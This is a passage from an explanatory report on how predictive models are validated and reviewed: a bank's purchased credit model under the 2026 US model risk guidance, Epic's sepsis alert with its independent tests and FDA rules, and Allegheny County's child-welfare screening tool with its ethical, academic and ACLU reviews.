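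A bank can learn a lot about such a model with only black-box access. It can run 5,000 of its own past applications through the model and compare the scores with what those borrowers later did. It can change one input at a time to see whether the score moves in a sensible direction. It can also build a simple model of its own and examine the applicants whom the two models score most differently.

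The bank should find out which lenders and years the vendor's training data came from. A model trained on well-paid city borrowers may do badly at a rural bank. If the bank's 5,000 loans were in the training data, perhaps because the bank shares records with a credit bureau, the test will make the model look more accurate than it is.

These tests can show that a score worked for the bank's past customers, but they show less about why it worked, so the bank has less warning of when it will stop working. That makes monitoring especially important for a bought model. The bank also needs a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

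Federal regulators have also proposed an update to their separate guidance on suppliers, which would be non-binding too. Under the proposal of September 11, 2026, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Regulators have extended the deadline for comments to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

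### What changed in 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict | Validators need enough independence to stay objective |
| Frequency | A review of each model at least once a year | No fixed interval; timing depends on the model, how it changes and the data available |
| Size of bank | All banks, with simpler arrangements at small ones | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
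| Enforceability | No statement that banks may disregard it | No enforceable standards; non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

The 2026 guidance changes the expectations on independence less than it appears to. The 2011 guidance already let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically, and the 2026 guidance still warns of conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. But the agencies dropped the explicit statement that validators should have no stake in the result. They added that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. A bank whose validators report to the head of lending would find the new wording easier to satisfy than the old.

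The annual review could simply confirm that earlier work still held, so it was never a full validation. The agencies have now replaced it with the bank's judgement. They still generally expect a bank to validate a model before first using it, but accept that an urgent business need may require using it sooner, in which case the bank should limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the new guidance, cites an earlier bulletin, from 2025, stating that community banks did not have to validate models every year.

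The $30 billion figure is a guide with exceptions. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The new guidance also covers less, because it excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. In 2011, the agencies had singled out spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as "particularly prone to model risk".

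A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states the main promise a little more narrowly, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance would cover the invented loan model even if it used machine learning, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions or an AI agent that gathers an applicant's documents and approves the loan. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and expect banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are still obliged to address the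 risks.

The OCC wrote in April that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk, particularly in banks' use of AI. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). There was no sign of it by early December.

Examiners had begun asking about AI anyway in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state supervisors had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

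On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and it first covers purpose, meaning what the bank permits a system to do. The case for independent validation is stronger when a failure could do more damage. By this reasoning, a simple program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework imposes no requirements on banks.

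### Tailoring and enforcement

The law firm Davis Polk writes that the 2011 guidance has been widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas, and that examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby for banks, had asked the government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk (CBA, 2025). There is a good case for this, since a model that forecasts withdrawals from cash machines does not need the same scrutiny as one that approves mortgages, and time spent validating the first leaves less for the second. Slow validation can also keep a poor model in use while a better one waits for approval.

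However, the 2011 guidance already told banks to match the rigour of validation to the complexity and importance of their models. The agencies could have dropped the annual review and raised the size threshold without promising not to criticise banks that ignore the rest.

That promise probably weakens validators inside the bank. Their authority comes partly from their managers, but being able to warn that examiners would object must also have helped. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation now needs to show a violation of law or an unsafe practice, which may be hard to do before the model has lost money. Banks also decide for themselves which models are immaterial and need little more than monitoring, much as insurers decide which of their models are high-risk.

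Some politicians want supervisors to have more power over banks' use of AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. That appeal concerned supervision in general. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which have kept agentic AI outside their guidance.

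It is too early to tell whether banks are validating less, or less well. If a bank approved a loan on the day the new guidance came out, using a model that predicts default within two years, it won't know until April 2028 whether the prediction was right.

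## A hospital sepsis alert tested by outside researchers

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors can easily miss it at first because its early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, occur in many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, the dominant US supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospital staff earlier. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff received an alert when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

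Epic's sepsis alert was part of a record system that many hospitals already used, and federal agencies were judging hospitals on sepsis. By 2021 Epic had 170 customers for the alert, representing hundreds of hospitals. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But according to STAT's *Breaking News* (2022), no third party had tested the model before its release, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed it, and nobody had measured its benefits in a randomised trial.

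Bank supervisors at the time expected banks to validate the models they bought. Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### The 2021 test

Andrew Wong also led what the researchers described as the first independent validation of the model, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. The team worked at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the alert, so they were independent of the developer but not of the hospital. They had scores and patient records that a complete outsider would have lacked.

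The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also counted if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code and, within six hours, two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

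The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. These included 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

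Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients. The alert could have made the most difference for the other 183, or one in every 38 patients flagged.

### What counted as sepsis, and when it began

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap between the two AUCs on how Epic had defined its target variable. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh thought Epic had used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients,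 but did not think its analysis was wrong.

The model's inputs included antibiotics, which caused a related problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how far the model depended on what clinicians already suspected. Using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

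| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before clinicians began testing or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Lactate can build up in the blood of very sick patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers counted only the predictions made before any such order, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may reflect how little information the record holds at that stage.

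Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. An antibiotic order is already in the record when the model calculates its score, so a reviewer who checked only the timing of the inputs would miss the problem. The reviewer also has to ask who creates each input and what that person already knows, because a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis gains little from an alert about it.

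### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. It argued that this threshold would suit a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, but that doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one, and that every hospital should tune the model before using it. But a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen the threshold for real alerts, and it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

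Epic also denied that the model was secret, since customers could see its full formula and inputs. That access helps hospitals that use the model, but not researchers elsewhere or hospitals still deciding whether to buy it.

The researchers considered the 183 patients too few to justify so many alerts, while Epic argued that staff might have missed them without the alerts. Which view is right depends on how much a hospital can spend on checking false alarms and how many alerts its nurses will answer before they start ignoring them.

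Epic's best argument was about outcomes. It cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A later before-and-after study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after one hospital introduced the alert. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this result could easily be biased because it relied on billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Still, a weak model could save lives if its alerts make staff look again at a patient, so a poor AUC does not prove that the alert was useless.

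### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic built the first model. The new version combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

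The first outside results were encouraging. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients, and found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. Wong and colleagues then tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they found the cutoff score at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

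| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version outperformed the original at every site, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most alerts were still false. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

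Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. They tested it against three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure (2,366 cases) and 0.85 under the CDC's definition (3,881 cases). A developer could therefore raise or lower the reported AUC considerably by choosing a different definition.

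They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check and concluded that performance did not fall significantly when they left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis. This is a clear improvement on the original, but the conclusion is a little too favourable. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC held up when they used only predictions from before the first antibiotic or culture order, but fell to 0.75 with only those from before the first lactate order.

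Sepsis-3 labels also depend on clinicians' decisions. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case. The definition may also set the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time set by Sepsis-3. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning time was 3.4 hours at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. A warning can therefore come before the defined onset but after many clinicians would have started treatment.

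### Judging the studies with PROBAST+AI

With so many validations to compare, a reviewer needs a way to tell which ones to trust. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models, whether the models use traditional statistics or AI. It has one part for how the developers built a model and another for how someone tested it. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, counts 16 questions in the first part and 18 in the second. Both parts cover four domains, which *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes as follows:

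- **Participants and data sources:** where the data came from, how people collected them, and whether they represent the intended patients.
- **Predictors:** how the study defined and prepared the input variables, and whether they would be available when someone used the model.
- **Outcome:** how and when the study defined and measured the target variable.
- **Analysis:** whether there were enough patients, how the researchers handled missing data, and whether they guarded against leakage and against fitting the model too closely to its training data.

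The reviewer answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or "no information". *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated a domain at high risk of bias if any answer was "no" or "probably no", and rated a study at low risk overall only if all four domains were at low risk. Reviewers separately judge whether the participants, predictors and outcome suit their own research question.

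The original Epic model would probably have failed on outcome, because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and the times when clinicians acted. The predictors could have passed the question about availability, for the reason given earlier, but a careful reviewer should have worried about their dependence on treatment decisions. An outsider without Epic's internal documents would have had to answer "no information" to many of the questions about analysis.

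The tests by outsiders do better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found no significant risk of bias in the three studies of the original sepsis model that it pooled. This finding is about the quality of the studies, which can be sound even when they show that the model performs poorly.

The two studies from 2026 also differ in the outcome domain. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new alerts had gone live. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then looks correct. The researchers acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to the new model, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

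### When an alert is a medical device

In the United States, whether such software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. A 2016 law excludes software for health professionals from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

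The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional. Such software fails the third or fourth condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports a time-critical decision. A doctor with a rapidly worsening patient is unlikely to have time to study how the software reached its result.

A small change in software's intended use can change whether FDA oversees it. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, FDA will oversee it as a device. Marketing claims also matter, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* points out, so a vendor's advertising can bring a product under FDA oversight.

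The 2026 revision loosened some rules and removed a line from the third condition that had expressly ruled out support for time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that many people wrongly took this to mean urgent tools could now avoid regulation. The guidance is a non-binding interpretation of a binding law.

The FDA puts sepsis software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. A developer can get clearance by showing that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The developer must then run a quality system, label the product truthfully and report harmful events. Some later changes to the software require a new review.

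The first authorised AI tool of this kind was Sepsis ImmunoScore, from Prenosis. It is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared a tool from Bayesian Health for adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. These intended uses need different tests. An input that reflects a doctor's suspicion does little harm in a tool for patients already suspected of having sepsis, but it is a serious flaw in a tool meant to detect sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

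Bayesian Health's evidence covered 7,732 visits to four hospitals, with physicians reviewing cases to decide who had sepsis. The tool flagged 79.4% of patients with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged, according to Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc* (2026), a consultancy's summary and copy of the public file. The target listed in the summary required the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80% for both figures. The first figure missed it, but FDA cleared the tool.

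Only 11.7% of the flags from Bayesian Health's tool were correct, about the same as the share of flagged patients who had sepsis in the 2021 test of Epic's model. But Bayesian Health's tool caught far more of the sepsis cases, and sepsis was less than half as common among its patients, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. A reviewer who compared only the share of correct alerts would wrongly conclude that the two tools were equally good.

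The company calls its product the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. If that is right, hundreds of hospitals had been relying on Epic's model for the same purpose without FDA clearance.

### Why the same model does better at one hospital than another

The pooled AUC for Epic's original model was 0.65 across 922,754 patients or visits, but nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't learn much from the average about how the model would perform on its own wards.

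One reason is that hospitals treat different patients. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients often have abnormal test results already, which makes those developing sepsis harder to pick out. The new version shows a similar pattern. It did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the Michigan and Oregon centres, where more began later in the stay.

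The alert's performance also depends on how quickly a hospital gets blood counts, which varies, because the new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour without one. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before the model could give them a reliable score. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded these patients. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would therefore have caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

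Hospitals also cannot simply copy each other's thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught with 37, and would have missed many more cases at 37. Training the model on local data adds to the problem because each hospital then has its own version, and a test of one version is only indirect evidence about another.

The results can also change over time. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The new disease may have made the patients so different that the model became less accurate, though even accurate alerts can be a burden when wards are full.

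Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. It makes sense to run the model silently first, as Mass General Brigham did, then test it again after it goes live and whenever the patients, the software or the hospital's routines change. This takes staff and data that a small hospital may not have. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to pay for data scientists to do this work. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models, in which case developers would have to publish their results and variables or share their data and code on request.

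## A child-welfare screening model in Allegheny County, reviewed several times

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Ethicists, evaluators, university researchers and a civil liberties group have reviewed it. Two ethicists found its use "ethically appropriate", while the civil liberties group concluded that the model perpetuates racial bias.

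### The decision and the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, such as those of truancy, drug use by parents or less serious neglect. These made up 79% of all reports in 2017. A call screener collects information and recommends whether to investigate the report ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). A supervisor makes the final decision.

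A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool under a contract with the county. The team trained it on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The team had about 800 facts for each report, including the family's earlier contact with child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records, and use of public mental health services. These records do not include a parent's visits to a private therapist.

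For each child on a report, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The tool converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each number covering 5% of the children in the developers' test data. The screener gets one result for the whole report, based on the highest score of any child on it.

If that score is 18 or more and a child is under 16, the screener sees a "high risk" label and the default is to investigate. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low risk" and the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default. Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly influence what they conclude about a family.

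The tool's target variable is whether the authorities remove a child from home, which is only a proxy for harm, as cost was for illness in the care-management algorithm. The county has nonetheless described the tool as having the "singular goal of improving child safety", and its current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal misses children whose suffering nobody discovers, and it includes children whom the agency should have left at home. If the authorities used to remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, the model would learn to give Black children higher scores.

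A reviewer can test such a proxy against an outcome the agency doesn't control. In 2020, the developers published a comparison of scores with hospital treatment for injuries. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists it among their papers.

The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again, and screeners saw whichever of the two scores was higher. Repeat reports were a weaker target, since a hostile neighbour can report a family repeatedly. The county dropped this prediction in version 2, introduced in December 2018, because a high score might not reflect serious abuse or neglect.

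### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county commissioned two ethicists, Dare and Gambrill, to review the planned design. Their *Ethical Analysis* (2017) was based on two papers by the developers, and they did not test the model. Neither had built the tool, though a member of the development team also worked at Dare's university, Auckland.

Their main argument compared the tool with existing practice, in which staff were already deciding which families to investigate and making mistakes. A more accurate method would wrongly suspect fewer families and miss fewer children in danger, so they saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". The argument depends on the tool being more accurate than the alternatives, and they accepted that it was without testing it.

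Dare and Gambrill recognised that the records reflected racial disparities, with Black children almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system. A model trained on police stops has a similar problem, because its predictions direct officers back to the people they used to stop. The two ethicists thought the county's tool was different, since a high score would lead to a closer look at the family and to help. But an investigation can also end with a judge removing a child. The ethicists therefore made their approval subject to recommendations, including trained staff, enough money, continued monitoring, and help that was "supportive rather than punitive".

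The reviewers also considered that families had never consented to this use of their records. They found the tool easier to justify than scoring every child at birth, which the developers had considered, because it would score families only after someone had reported a concern. They still wanted rules on using information about relatives who were not the main subject of a call.

In *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county replied that consent and privacy were not relevant because screeners could already look up the same data. The county accepted most of the other advice. It gave staff three hours of training, hired two outside evaluators, and adopted a policy that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement. In practice, a screener who wanted to reject a report with one of the highest removal scores needed a supervisor's approval.

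### The Stanford evaluations

One of the two evaluators, the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates, studied how the county introduced the tool. The other, a Stanford University team, won a competitive contract to measure the tool's effects. The county gave the Stanford team anonymised records, and two peer reviewers commented on drafts. The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

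Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 34,000 from after it. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

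| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children screened in | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| Accurate screen-ins, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate screen-ins, white children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Accurate screen-ins, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate screen-outs, all children | 85.0% | 84.3% |

After adjusting for differences between the two groups, the evaluators estimated that staff accurately screened in about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. Staff also wrongly screened out about 11 more a month, though this increase could be due to chance. The improvement partly faded with time, and screeners did not become significantly more consistent with one another. The evaluators concluded that the tool had "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes".

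In its summary, the county was more positive about race, saying that the tool had reduced disparities in how often the agency opened cases. In the table, the gap in accurate screen-ins between Black and white children shrinks from 8.0 percentage points to 1.1, almost entirely because the figure for white children rose. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the additional white families needed the agency's attention, and the evaluators pointed out that nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group. They found no large or consistent differences by race in the tool's effects.

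The evaluation also couldn't fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. When the tool launched, the county stopped requiring a home visit before screening out children aged four to six. Dare and Gambrill had noted evidence that such visits reduced racial disparities. The drop in accurate screen-outs was largest in that age group, so the new policy on visits may have caused it. By the time the evaluation came out, the county had replaced the version of the tool that was evaluated.

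The Stanford team did a second evaluation, which the county summarises in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). It covered about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021, partly during the pandemic. Reports that the county is legally required to investigate served as a comparison, since the tool could not affect those decisions. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated fewer low-scoring children and more high-scoring ones, and fewer investigated children were later removed from home.

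The share of investigated children for whom the agency opened a case fell by 20%. In the first evaluation, a rise in this share had counted in the tool's favour. The county attributed the fall to other policies, which is plausible because the share fell by a similar 18.4% in the comparison group.

The racial gap shrank by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals, but only the figure for case openings was statistically significant. The Department of Human Services repeated all three figures in its 2024 review of research, under the heading "The AFST is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities", without mentioning that two of them were not statistically significant.

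### How screeners used the score

University researchers chose their own questions but relied on the county for data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault in the tool's first version to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the correct one. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They had heard the call, which the model had not used. Most of the errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would respond to large ones.

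Staff often disagreed with the tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018 they followed 61% of its automatic recommendations to investigate.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. Shortly after the researchers completed their paper, county staff told them that some of their data contained errors, such as multiple identification numbers for the same child, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the analyses on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

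| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The researchers concluded that staff had reduced the disparity the tool would have produced alone. The size of that hypothetical disparity depends partly on their assumption that the tool would have screened in every child it rated high risk, 58% of the total. The county's rule made investigation the default for a smaller group, which included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

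The corrected data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. The tool had seemed 4.5 points more accurate, but in the new analysis it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which was better. This weakens the ethicists' argument, which assumed that the tool was more accurate.

Screeners had little idea how the tool worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study in which they made a game of working it out together, and the county's review of research adds that some reran the tool with slightly different data. Some also felt pressure to follow it. More recent research suggests that child-welfare staff use risk scores selectively. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found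 that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

### The ACLU's analysis

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reviewed the tool on its own initiative, working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians. At the ACLU's request, the county supplied records with about 800 variables, the weights that several versions of the model gave to them, and three months of scores from early 2021. This was far more than a black-box test needs. *The Devil is in the Details*, which the reviewers published in 2023, mainly covers the version in use in July 2021.

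They argued that the developers had made policy decisions as if they were technical ones. One was to give each household the highest score of any child in it. In the ACLU's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the whole family is labeled "high risk".

The reviewers found that most scores were about equally common among Black and non-Black children. But when each household received one label, 33% of Black households were labeled high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the difference. Screeners saw one result for each household, but the developers had mostly reported how well the tool worked for individual children.

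The ACLU also criticised variables that families can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. The juvenile probation variable applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of other households. The reviewers retrained the model without such variables to find out whether it needed them. Without the juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing all the "ever" variables, including those on jail and public benefits, gave the same result.

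That is good evidence that the county could have left these variables out with little loss of accuracy. But doing so would have only slightly narrowed the racial gap among reports involving five or more people. For those reports, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the "ever" variables, the gap was 15.6 points. These figures describe the tool's recommendations, which staff often rejected.

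### Why the verdicts differ

The reviewers compared different groups, so their findings on race seem to contradict each other. Suppose a county receives reports about 100 Black families and 100 white families, and the tool gives high scores to more of the Black families.

| | Black families | White families |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60 | 40 |
| Before the tool: high scorers investigated | 70% | 60% |
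| Before the tool: low scorers investigated | 40% | 40% |
| **Before the tool: total investigated** | **58** | **48** |
| With the tool: high scorers investigated | 80% | 80% |
| With the tool: low scorers investigated | 30% | 30% |
| **With the tool: total investigated** | **60** | **50** |

Two reviewers can correctly report different results because they compare different families. One compares families with the same score and finds that a ten-point gap among high scorers has disappeared. The other compares all the Black families with all the white families and finds a ten-point gap both before and after.

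Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan made the first kind of comparison. They found that the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Nobody commissioned their study, but two of the three disclosed that they had built the tool. The Stanford team also adjusted for scores. The ACLU and Stapleton's team mainly made the second kind of comparison and found large gaps in what the tool recommended.

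Comparing families with the same score makes sense if the same score means the same danger to a child, which may not be true if past removals were biased. *Better Together?* (2025), an experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, found that access to the scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Allegheny County, the Colorado researchers also found that the gap between Black and white children in hospital stays for injuries shrank by 56%. This is stronger evidence about safety because a child welfare agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital, but it comes from a different tool in a different county.

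The ethicists, Dare and Gambrill, found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool, but the ACLU's test suggests one. If two models are almost equally accurate, and one counts a teenager's old probation record against the whole family, accuracy is a poor reason for choosing that one. Dare and Gambrill had compared the tool with the county's existing practice, not with other versions of it.

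### The county's response and the tool today

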